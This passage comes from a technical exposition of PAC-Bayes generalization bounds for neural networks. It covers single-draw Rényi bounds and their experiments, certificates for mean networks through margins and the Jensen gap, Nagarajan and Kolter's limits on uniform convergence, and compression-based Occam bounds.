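which approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and grows with $\alpha$. Their theorem is that, for any positive function $\phi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $S$ and $w\sim Q_S$,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\phi(w,S)\le D_\alpha(Q_S\|P)+\frac{2\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac2\delta+\ln\mathbb{E}_{S'}\,\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\left[\phi(w',S')^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\right].$$

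The proof uses Markov's inequality twice, with half the failure probability each time. The first use limits $\phi$ at the drawn network by its average over the posterior. Hölder's inequality then bounds that average by the Rényi divergence and an average over the prior, and the second use of Markov's inequality handles the training set. Choosing $\phi$ so that the left side becomes $n\,\mathrm{kl}$, and setting $\alpha=2$, gives

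$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\,\|\,L(w)\big)\le\frac{D_2(Q_S\|P)+\ln\frac{16\sqrt n}{\delta^3}}{n}.$$

The only term that now depends on the draw is the network's own training error. However, the divergence is larger. For the Gaussians above, $D_\alpha$ is $\alpha$ times the KL, so at $\alpha=2$ the divergence doubles and the certificate in the worked example rises from about 11.2% to 18.8%. A smaller $\alpha$ avoids most of this increase, although the confidence term grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the example, the best $\alpha$ is about 1.03, which gives 11.6%, but one has to choose it before seeing the data or accept a looser bound for trying several.

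### What the experiments found

Viallard and his co-authors tested both kinds of bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on half of the training images and treated the weights after each epoch as the centre of a candidate prior. They kept the candidate that did best on the other half and accounted for that choice with a union bound over the epochs. They then used that same half to adjust the posterior's mean by minimizing the bound, with the noise variance fixed, and drew 400 networks from the resulting posterior. Each figure below is an average over those 400 networks, except the standard certificate, which uses them to estimate the Gibbs predictor's training error.

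| Dataset | Learning rate | Noise variance | Test error of drawn networks | Rényi certificate | Density-ratio certificate (Rivasplata) | Standard certificate, Gibbs predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.77% | 1.31% | 1.31% | 3.63% |
| MNIST | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1.36% | 2.14% | 3.84% | 4.86% |
| MNIST | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | – | 1.08% | 25.42% | 3.26% |
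| Fashion-MNIST | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 10.35% | 10.73% | 10.82% | 15.60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 10.15% | 10.95% | 13.87% | 15.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | – | 30.20% | 68.83% | 36.82% |

The test errors are for the networks trained on the Rényi bound, which gave the lowest certificate in 20 of the 24 settings. The Catoni and Blanchard–Fleuret versions mostly behaved like Rivasplata's.

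The large gaps between the Rényi and density-ratio columns come from training. The gradient of the density-ratio penalty with respect to the mean is $(\mu+\epsilon-m)/\sigma^2$, which contains the noise vector. The noise averages out over many steps, but when $\sigma$ is small it dominates the gradient at each step, and the mean drifts away from the prior. In the third row, the log density ratio reached about 7,600 nats, while the Rényi divergence of the posterior in the Rényi column was about 2.

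One can avoid this without the Rényi bound, however. The theorem holds for any training procedure, so one can train on the KL or Rényi objective, whose penalty has no noise, and then compute the certificate from the density ratio. For the same Gaussian posterior and $\delta=0.05$, the density-ratio certificate is lower than the Rényi one (with $\alpha=2$) unless the noise exceeds the KL plus 8 nats, which happens in about 3 draws in 100,000. The Rényi divergence is useful as a training objective, but I see no reason to report its certificate.

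In the first row of the table, the standard certificate is nearly three times as high as the disintegrated one because it estimates the Gibbs predictor's average training error from only 400 networks, which turns a measured 0.92% into an upper limit of about 3.1%. The KL divergence is almost zero, so it can't explain the gap. With the 150,000 networks that Dziugaite and Roy used, the standard certificate would be about 1.3%, the same as the disintegrated one. This calculation assumes $\delta=0.05$ and ten candidate priors, which roughly reproduces the published figures. The disintegrated bound therefore saves a great deal of computation, since it requires measuring the training error of only one network.

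The tiny divergences also mean that these posteriors barely moved from their priors, so the networks learned nearly everything from the first half of the data. The certificates are therefore close to a test on held-out images, as with the learned priors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Such a test, with the same allowance for ten candidates, would give about 1.1% in the first row.

In *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) applied both theorems to distributions over complete weighted votes, such as the Dirichlet posteriors that Leblanc and Germain also used. Drawing one vote and keeping it gives a fixed predictor whose certificate has no factor of 2. They report certificates competitive with those for a vote redrawn at every query, shorter training, and a substantial improvement over bounds based on the Gibbs risk.

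### Which network the guarantee covers

To use the certificate, one has to deploy the noisy network $\mu+\epsilon$. The certificate doesn't cover the mean network, because a Gaussian draws the mean with probability zero and the theorem allows the bound to fail on any set of probability up to $\delta$. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.01, practically every draw lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean. The missing coverage is easy to overlook because the formula still gives a number at the mean. For the equal-width Gaussians above, the log density ratio there equals the KL, so the result looks like an ordinary certificate.

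Adding noise to the weights can reduce accuracy. A network drawn at random should have roughly the Gibbs predictor's error. In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, that error was well above the mean network's with random priors and about equal to it with learned priors.

If one draws 100 networks and keeps the one with the lowest training error, the chance that its certificate is false may be much higher than 5%. A union bound over $M$ draws fixes this by adding $\ln M$ nats to the density-ratio bound. For 100 draws that is 4.6 nats, which makes no visible difference in the worked example. Someone who doesn't know in advance how many draws they will make can give the $k$-th draw a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these probabilities add up to $\delta$.

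When the KL is small, the correction is no longer negligible. For the first MNIST row, choosing the best of 400 networks under the Rényi bound adds about 18 nats and raises the certificate from 1.31% to roughly 1.5%. The errors of the 400 networks had a spread of only about 0.02 percentage points, so the best would probably be about 0.06 points better than the average, which is too little to justify the higher certificate.

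The same correction applies when someone redraws until a network passes a check, or reruns the procedure with several random seeds and publishes the best result. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) instead treats a whole set of networks as the random object. Its bounds hold for every member of the set at once, so one may choose freely among them. Fine-tuning the drawn network or rounding its weights produces a different network that none of these bounds covers.

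### Ordinary training as the random draw

Training usually starts from random weights, so the trained network is already a draw from the distribution of trained weights that those random starts produce. The single-draw bound covers this network directly, with no added noise, if one can compute the density of that distribution at the trained weights, but usually nobody can.

In a paper from 2022 that they revised in 2025, Eugenio Clerico and colleagues showed how to do it for gradient descent. The calculation follows the density along the training path. If a training step squeezes a small region of weight space to a tenth of its volume, the region still contains the same probability, so the density there becomes ten times higher. A step of size $\eta$ changes volumes by the determinant of $I-\eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective at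 step $t$. After $T$ steps,

$$\ln Q_S(w_T)=\ln P(w_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln\left|\det(I-\eta H_t)\right|,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the initial weights. If one also uses $P$ as the prior, the penalty is $\ln\frac{P(w_0)}{P(w_T)}$, which measures how much less typical the weights have become, plus the cost of the squeezing. The same approach covers stochastic gradient descent and methods with momentum.

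The formula requires an objective with second derivatives, which networks with ReLU units don't have everywhere. It also requires that no step map two different weight vectors to the same one, and a step size below the inverse of the largest curvature ensures this. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, so large networks would require estimates of the determinant.

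The penalty also keeps growing as training continues. Take a direction in weight space where the step size times the curvature is 0.1. Each step shrinks the distribution in that direction by 10%, so 100 steps add 10.5 nats to the penalty. With a thousand such directions, 60,000 examples and a training error of 1%, the error bound is at least about 20%. After another 100 steps it is 33%, although the network itself has hardly changed. If training ran until every starting point reached the same minimum, the distribution would become a point mass and the bound would be infinite.

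Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, start from a density they can write down. The user picks any function $g(w,S)$, for example a multiple of the training loss or a norm of the weights, and the posterior is the Gibbs distribution $Q_S(w)\propto e^{-g(w,S)}$. Its normalizing constant is unknown, but a second network $w'$ drawn from the prior is enough to bound it. The density ratio $Q_S(w')/P(w')$ averages at most 1 over such draws, so it exceeds $2/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. With a uniform prior over a bounded set of weights, this gives

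$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\,\|\,L(w)\big)\le\frac{g(w',S)-g(w,S)+\ln\frac{8\sqrt n}{\delta^2}}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $S$, $w'$ and $w$.

A network drawn from a uniform prior usually performs very badly, which loosens the bound. Let $g$ be $n$ times the training loss, which is cross-entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 0.54. If the trained network's loss is close to zero, the right-hand side of the bound is more than 0.5, and the certificate is about 40% even with no training errors. A smaller multiple of the loss lowers the penalty but produces worse networks. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network, the bound stayed close to the test error for large multiples only when the prior was built from half of the data. When $g$ was based on how far a norm of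 the weights was from its value in a trained network, every certificate was vacuous.

They did get tight certificates without a learned prior by letting $g$ depend on a second neural network, trained to predict the gap between training and test error. I doubt that these certificates hold. The bound is tight only if $g$ is nearly as low for a random network as for the trained one, but then the Gibbs distribution is close to uniform, and a true sample would probably be another terrible network. A certificate of 3% for a network with a 1% training error allows about 550 nats, while Dziugaite and Roy's posterior was 5,144 nats from its prior.

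The good networks came from the sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. It produces samples from the Gibbs distribution only in the limit of small steps and long runs. Viallard and his colleagues started it from a network already trained in the ordinary way and ran it for ten epochs, so the result was probably still close to that network.

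In one comparison, they skipped the sampling and evaluated the bound directly on the network from ordinary training, using an idealized $g$ based on the actual gap between training and test error. Some of the certificates were lower than the test error. Their explanation is that the Gibbs distribution would have been unlikely to produce that network.

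## The network at the centre of the distribution

Suppose a network has a single weight with a Gaussian posterior. The network gets every input wrong when the weight lies within 0.01 standard deviations of the mean, and every input right otherwise. The Gaussian puts about 0.8% of its probability in that band, so the Gibbs risk is about 0.8%, but the mean network has a risk of 100%. The risk of a majority vote is always at most twice the Gibbs risk. No constant factor gives such a bound for the mean network, because the band can be arbitrarily narrow.

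This mean network also gets every training example wrong, so measuring its training error would reveal the problem. A more contrived network passes that check. It answers correctly unless its weight has a finite binary expansion. It then decodes the digits into a list of images, and answers correctly on those images and wrongly on all others. A Gaussian draws such a number with probability zero, so the Gibbs risk is 0. But if the posterior is centred on a number that encodes the training set, the mean network has a training error of 0 and a risk of about 100%. The code can start very late in the expansion, so the mean can almost equal the prior's mean and the KL can be close to zero.

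Averaging weights can fail even in ordinary networks. Two hidden ReLU units can compute $|x|$ if one has input weight 1, the other has input weight −1, and the output adds them up. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but the average of the original and swapped networks has input weights of 0 and outputs zero for every $x$. The same thing happens with more hidden units if a posterior treats all their orderings alike, as in Dziugaite and Roy's argument for lowering the KL. Every hidden unit then has the same mean weights, so the mean network can compute no more than a network with one hidden unit. A narrow Gaussian around one ordering avoids this problem, but no theorem about the Gibbs risk guarantees that the Gaussian is narrow enough.

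The simplest assumption that extends the certificate to the mean predictor is that the loss is convex in the weights. By Jensen's inequality, the mean predictor's risk is then at most the Gibbs risk, so the same certificate holds for it. Logistic regression meets this assumption because its cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights. Deep networks don't, as the example with $|x|$ shows: averaging the weights of two perfect networks gives a network that is far from perfect, which couldn't happen with a convex loss.

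### Margins and a truncated posterior

If the correct class leads every other class by 10 points, noise that moves each score by less than 5 points can't change the prediction. Langford, Shawe-Taylor and McAllester used this margin to prove guarantees for linear classifiers. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks.

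Let $L_\gamma(w)$ be the probability that a fresh example has a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ the share of training examples with such a margin. At $\gamma=0$, these are the ordinary error rates, with ties counted as errors. Adding zero-mean Gaussian noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$ gives a distribution over weights with mean $w$. Assume that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input.

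The proof throws away the draws that fail this test and keeps the others as a truncated posterior. Each network $\tilde w$ in it has margins within $\gamma/2$ of the mean network's, because two scores can each move by up to $\gamma/4$. Wherever the mean network errs, $\tilde w$ therefore has a margin below $\gamma/2$. And wherever $\tilde w$ has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the mean network's margin there is below $\gamma$. In symbols,

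$$L_0(w)\le L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w).$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average of $L_{\gamma/2}$ over the truncated posterior in terms of the average of $\hat L_{\gamma/2}$, which joins the two inequalities. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}}.$$

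The one-weight network from the start of the section fails the assumption, because more than 99% of the noise draws reverse its answers.

Truncation itself need not loosen the bound much. Discarding half the draws raises the KL from $K$ to at most $2(K+1)$ nats. In the earlier example, with 60,000 training examples, a KL of 5,000 nats and 1% of training examples inside the margin, the published formula then gives a bound of 117%, while the same argument with the kl form gives 18.8%. If 99% of the draws pass the test instead of half, the KL rises by only about 1%, and the bound for the mean network is about 11.3%, against 11.2% for the Gibbs predictor.

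The expensive part is showing that the noise is harmless on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has seen. Neyshabur and colleagues do this with the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Take a network with $d$ weight matrices whose spectral norms are $s_1,\dots,s_d$, and inputs of length at most $B$. Let $r_i$ be the spectral norm of the noise in layer $i$ as a fraction of $s_i$. If every $r_i$ is at most $1/d$, the outputs move by at most

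$$e\,B\,s_1s_2\cdots s_d\,(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_d).$$

The proof bounds the disturbance layer by layer. Layer $i$ multiplies the size of the incoming disturbance by at most $(1+1/d)s_i$ and adds a new disturbance from its own noise. The ReLU units never increase distances. Across all the layers, the factors $(1+1/d)$ multiply to at most $e$.

One then picks the largest noise level $\sigma$ for which the outputs stay within $\gamma/4$ in at least half the draws. The prior must have the same $\sigma$ but can't depend on the trained weights, so one uses a grid of values fixed in advance, as Dziugaite and Roy did. The prior is centred at zero, so the KL divergence is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$.

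Everything in the final bound can be computed from the trained network and the training set, and the only assumption about the data is a limit on the length of the inputs. But the bound is vacuous by a huge factor. A common random initialization gives weight matrices of width 1,000 a spectral norm of 2 and entries of typical size 0.03. With three such matrices, inputs of length 10 and a margin of 10, the permitted noise is about 0.00002 per weight, and the KL is about 3.6 trillion nats, or 60 million per training example. Neyshabur and colleagues describe Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bound as much tighter. They also show that their own bound beats one based on counting parameters only when the weight matrices concentrate their effect in relatively few directions, which matrices that look random don't do.

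### Checking the noise only on real inputs

Yi and colleagues interpret the product of spectral norms as the global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The network reaches this limit only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, which doesn't happen on most real inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) replaced this worst case with measurements on the training inputs.

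Adding noise to the weights and checking the outputs on the training images shows whether the network is resilient to noise on those images. The argument also needs resilience on fresh inputs, but assuming this would mean assuming part of the conclusion. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore list conditions that make the network resilient at a given input, and prove that if these hold on the training set, they usually hold on fresh inputs too.

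This is possible because the proof handles the conditions in order, from the lowest layer up. Each layer has a group of input-dependent quantities, such as the values entering its hidden units (the pre-activations), and the condition is that each quantity clears a fixed threshold. The framework requires that noise hardly moves the quantities in a layer when the conditions for the layers below it roughly hold. The proof can then treat a failed condition in that layer like a classification error with a margin, and bound how often it occurs on fresh inputs. The final condition is the classification margin itself.

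For ReLU networks the resulting bound avoids the product of spectral norms and applies to the original trained network. Its one unrealistic requirement is that every pre-activation on every training example must stay away from zero, where noise could switch the unit on or off. The bound grows in inverse proportion to the distance from zero of the closest pre-activation. A network with 3,000 hidden units has 180 million pre-activations on 60,000 images. If they were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the closest would be around 0.00000003 from zero. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that this would make the bound large in practice. They found the other conditions realistic, and attribute the problem to the conditions they chose for ReLU networks, not to the framework.

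### Letting the noise do some damage

Both of these arguments need noise that almost never matters. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, instead allow the noise to change some margins by a lot and add the probability of this to the bound. Leaving out constants, their bound for smooth predictors is

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{2n}+c_0\,e^{-\min(c_2\gamma^2,\;c_1\gamma)},$$

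where the constants $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ control how much a Gaussian disturbance can move the margin.

The noise on each weight also depends on curvature. A weight's posterior is as wide as the prior if the training loss is flat in that weight's direction, and narrower if the loss curves sharply. If the curvature is 100 times the threshold $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's width, the posterior is ten times narrower than the prior, which adds at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats to the KL divergence. Below the threshold, the width adds nothing. The KL divergence also grows with the distance each weight has moved from its initial value. So the bound is low if the weights that moved far during training ended up in flat directions, even if weights that barely moved have sharp curvature.

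The argument for ReLU networks uses the fact that each input switches on a particular set of units. Ignoring the other units for that input leaves a deep linear network, which is smooth. Because noise can change which units are on, the margin has to be larger by an amount that depends on the depth and the size of the weights.

The bound requires measuring the margins, the diagonal of the Hessian and the distance from initialization. Its weak point is the exponential term, which, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out, does not shrink with more data. If this term equals 0.05, the bound stays above 5% even with a billion examples. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the term but puts more training examples inside the margin. Banerjee and colleagues checked that the bound moves in the right direction, and did not try to make it numerically tight. In their experiments, it fell as the training set grew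 and rose with the share of random labels, even though the training error stayed at zero.

Biggs and Guedj proved a margin bound in 2022 without such a leftover term, for the shallow erf networks whose output is an exact average over networks with sign units. Write $U$ for the hidden layer's weights, $U^0$ for their initial values, $V$ for the output weights, $V_\infty$ for the largest entry of $V$ in absolute value and $K$ for the number of hidden units. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible score, $V_\infty K$, divided by the margin $\gamma$. In the version that Lemire Paquin and colleagues state, the error rate is at most

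$$\frac1n+\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L_\gamma+\frac1n\;\Big|\;\varepsilon\right),\qquad
\varepsilon\approx\frac{34\,\rho^2\ln n}{nK}\left(\|U-U^0\|^2+\frac{2\ln 2}{V_\infty^2}\,\|V\|^2\right),$$

where $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q\,|\,\varepsilon)$ is the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le\varepsilon$, and I have dropped two small logarithmic terms from $\varepsilon$.

We can understand the form of $\varepsilon$ by replacing the exact average with an average of $T$ random sign networks. The $T$ needed for the two to agree to within the margin, except with probability $1/n$, grows with $\ln n$ and with $\rho^2$. The KL for $T$ draws is $T$ times the KL for one.

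This bound needs no unmeasured constants, and its main restriction is the architecture. Its value depends heavily on the margin. Suppose there are ten classes, the output weights are all the same size, and the margin is a tenth of the largest possible score. With 60,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is then at least 8.6, so the bound exceeds 99.9% even if the hidden weights never moved. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues computed the bound for their trained networks on MNIST, it was 100%. In a separate 2022 paper on shallow networks, Biggs and Guedj reported nonvacuous bounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for fixed networks of this type, with one hidden layer.

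### The Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid margins altogether and start from an identity. For any loss, any posterior $Q$ and its mean $\bar w$,

$$L(\bar w)=\hat L_S(\bar w)+\big[L(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\Omega,$$

$$\Omega=\big[L(\bar w)-L(Q)\big]-\big[\hat L_S(\bar w)-\hat L_S(Q)\big].$$

The **Jensen gap** is the loss at the mean minus the average loss over the posterior. $\Omega$ is the Jensen gap on fresh data minus the Jensen gap on the training data. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the bracket in the first line, so $\Omega$ is exactly the term added by moving from the Gibbs predictor to the mean network.

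In the worked example, the Gibbs predictor has a training error of 1% and a certificate of 11.2%. If the mean network has a training error of 0.5%, its risk is at most 10.7% plus $\Omega$. The identity also distinguishes the two artificial networks introduced at the start of the section. With the narrow band, the Jensen gap is 99.2 points on both the training data and fresh data, so $\Omega$ is zero. The problem there is already visible in the training error of 100%. With the coded weight, the gap is zero on the training data and 100 points on fresh data, so $\Omega$ is 100 points.

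The identity holds without smoothness, but bounding $\Omega$ requires it. Training chooses the mean after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all means in some set at once. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the set of all weight vectors of length at most $R$, and a Gaussian posterior with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. The loss must have slope at most $\ell$ as a function of the scores, and that slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$. The scores must be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. The Jensen gap at any single input must be at most $\sigma^2B$ for some constant $B$ (not the input length from before).

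They then bound the Rademacher complexity of the set of Jensen gaps, which measures how well functions in a set can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. If the set can't match random signs, its averages on the training data are close to its averages on fresh data. For a loss with values between 0 and 1, the result is

$$L(\bar w)\le\hat L_S(\bar w)+\frac{2cR\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\beta^2J+\ell^2H}+8\sigma^2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}},$$

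where $c$ is a fixed constant, $J$ measures how strongly the scores react to small changes in the weights, and $H$ measures how curved that reaction is. A flat region of weight space has small $J$ and $H$. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the first two penalties but makes the KL larger. Unlike the exponential term in Banerjee and colleagues' bound, all the penalties shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

A smooth loss can be an upper bound on the error rate, though it can't equal it. The one used here is twice the sum, over the wrong classes, of a sigmoid of that class's score minus the correct class's score. Whenever the network errs, at least one of these sigmoids is at least one half, so the loss is at least 1. An ordinary gradient method can minimize such a loss directly, but not the margin loss.

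They tested the bound on MNIST with the same kind of shallow erf network. $J$ and $H$ involve a maximum over all permitted weights, which nobody can compute, so they used the largest values they saw during training, estimated by sampling. They acknowledge that this makes the numbers optimistic and not certified. Even so, the bound was 100% at the real sample size. To compare it with Biggs and Guedj's margin bound, they had to assume 6 billion or 100 billion training examples.

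In that comparison, the Jensen-gap bound grew more slowly with width. With a learning rate of 0.01, doubling the number of hidden units multiplied the margin bound by about 1.7 and the Jensen-gap bound by about 1.2, while the test error stayed almost the same. A simplified version of $J$ and $H$ also worked as a penalty during training, although it doesn't give a guarantee. For an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 trained with batches of 4,096 images, the penalty raised the test accuracy from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%.

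### Whether any uniform bound can work

Every argument in this section except the one from convexity gives a bound that holds for all networks at once. **Uniform convergence** means that training error and risk are close for every predictor in a set at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) questioned whether bounds of this type can explain why trained networks generalize.

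Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell with the size of the training set as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound, and a similar one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by more than half and makes the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Banerjee and colleagues report that their own bound decreases with more data across several depths, widths and batch sizes.

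Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which no uniform bound could succeed. The simplest, in round numbers, is a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with labels +1 or −1. One coordinate of each input carries the signal. It has the same sign as the label and a size of about 0.032, so its square is 1/1,000. The other million coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 4. Training sets the weight vector to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

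On a fresh input, the signal contributes $1{,}000\times1/1{,}000=1$ to the score in favour of the correct label. The input's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training inputs, so it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The classifier therefore almost never makes a mistake. On a training example, the score also includes that example's noise multiplied by itself, which adds 4, so the total is about 5.

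Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. But the score for each example is then about $1-4=-3$, so the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong even though its risk is nearly zero.

A uniform bound has to cover every pairing of a classifier with a typical dataset. Even among only the classifiers that training produces from typical datasets, all of which have a risk of at most $\epsilon$, some classifier has a gap of at least $1-\epsilon$ between its risk and its empirical error on some typical dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the same for two neural networks, a wide one with ReLU units and an infinitely wide one with exponential units and a frozen hidden layer. They describe such classifiers as having a simple decision boundary overall, with microscopic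 complexities that a uniform bound has to account for.

They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these cases too, and one can see why from the kl form. Suppose the posterior consists of classifiers that behave like the trained one, with an error of 1% on fresh data and 99% on the reversed dataset. The theorem applies to the reversed dataset as well, with the same probability, and covers every posterior, including this one. It requires

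$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\ge\mathrm{kl}(0.99\,\|\,0.01)\approx4.5.$$

Computing the certificate on the original training set doesn't change the KL. The right-hand side is at least 4.5, so the certificate is at least 98.9%, even with no training errors. Neither a different data-independent prior nor drawing one network from the posterior helps, since the bound for a typical draw includes a penalty about as large as the KL.

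Dziugaite and Roy's posterior for MNIST had a KL divergence from its prior of only 0.094 nats per example. By the same calculation, networks drawn from it can't, on average, fail in this way on a dataset built from their training images by an equally harmless change. The construction therefore shows that PAC-Bayes bounds fail for any distribution that keeps the trained classifier's sensitivity to its own training noise, but not that they fail for every network on real data.

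The result has other limits. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) includes the same caveat. Their definition also counts gaps between empirical error and risk in both directions, and in their example the empirical error is higher than the risk, which is harmless. A bound only on how far the risk exceeds the empirical error would hold trivially for these classifiers, because their risk is at most $\epsilon$, but one would have to know that already. They respond that nearly all existing techniques bound both directions.

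Uniform convergence may fail for one algorithm on one data distribution even though the algorithm does well there. This does not contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

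One way out might be to let the set of predictors depend on the training data. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds for such sets, provided that replacing one training example changes the predictors' losses only slightly at every possible input. The linear classifier violates this condition. If the noise in a training example is reversed, the classifier gets the resulting input wrong, but it gets the same input right if the original example wasn't in the training set. Replacing that one example therefore changes the loss at this input from 1 to 0.

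Two replies from 2020 came closer to defending uniform convergence. One of them, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, studies a linear regression problem in which the learned predictor fits noisy training data exactly and still generalizes. It confirms that a two-sided uniform bound can't explain this, but shows that a uniform bound restricted to predictors with zero training error can. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, that restriction would exclude the pairing of the classifier with the reversed dataset, because the classifier doesn't fit that dataset.

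Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bound the risk of the learned predictor through a simpler surrogate. In the example with round numbers, one can make the surrogate by deleting the noise coordinates from the weight vector. Only the sign of the remaining weight matters, so there are two possible surrogates, and Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound limits the surrogate's risk to 4.3% with 95% confidence. The trained classifier almost never disagrees with the surrogate on fresh inputs, so its risk is also low. This last step requires knowing how the data are generated. For a real network, nobody knows in advance which part of the weights is noise, so one has to construct the surrogate and measure the disagreement.

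## Compressed copies, surrogate models and held-out data

One can also certify a fixed network without putting a Gaussian distribution around it, by compressing it until it has a short description, comparing it with a simpler network that already has a certificate, or testing it on data not used in training.

### Counting the bits in a network

The Occam bound certifies one network from a countable list, and a network described in $b$ bits contributes about $b\ln 2$ nats to the bound's complexity term. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to modern networks by removing most of the weights and rounding the rest to a few shared values. The description lists the positions of the remaining weights, the shared values, and which value each weight takes. Decoding also requires the description's length. If the prior treats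 all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits as equally likely, encoding the length adds 72 bits, or about 50 nats.

The compressed networks still worked when Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. The noise lowers the bound's complexity term, but the certificate then covers noisy copies of the compressed network, not the compressed network itself. With both compression and noise, they certified an error of at most 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing has an error of 99.9%. The ImageNet certificate was the first nonvacuous one for that dataset.

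Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the description by restricting training from the start. A network with $D$ weights begins at random weights $\theta_0$, and training can only move it within a random subspace of much lower dimension $d$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

Here $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ holds the $d$ numbers that training adjusts. A random seed chosen in advance generates both $\theta_0$ and $P$, so only $w$ has to be described. With ten million weights and $d=1{,}000$, a dense $P$ would have ten billion entries, so $P$ is built from much smaller matrices.

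They then round each entry of $w$ to one of $L$ levels, which they adjust during training together with $w$. Arithmetic coding gives common levels shorter codes than rare ones, so the average cost per entry comes close to the entropy $H$ of the level frequencies, in bits. The whole description takes at most

$$\lceil dH\rceil+L\,\big(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil\big)+2$$

bits, where the middle term stores each level's value and its frequency. With $d=1{,}000$, seven levels and an entropy of 2.5 bits, that is 2,684 bits, or 336 bytes. Storing the same 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each would take 32,000 bits.

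Lotfi and colleagues use a prior that adds about $2\ln\ell$ nats for the length of an $\ell$-bit description, which brings the total here to about 1,876 nats. With 60,000 training examples, a training error of 1% and 95% confidence, the kl form of the Occam bound gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the true error.

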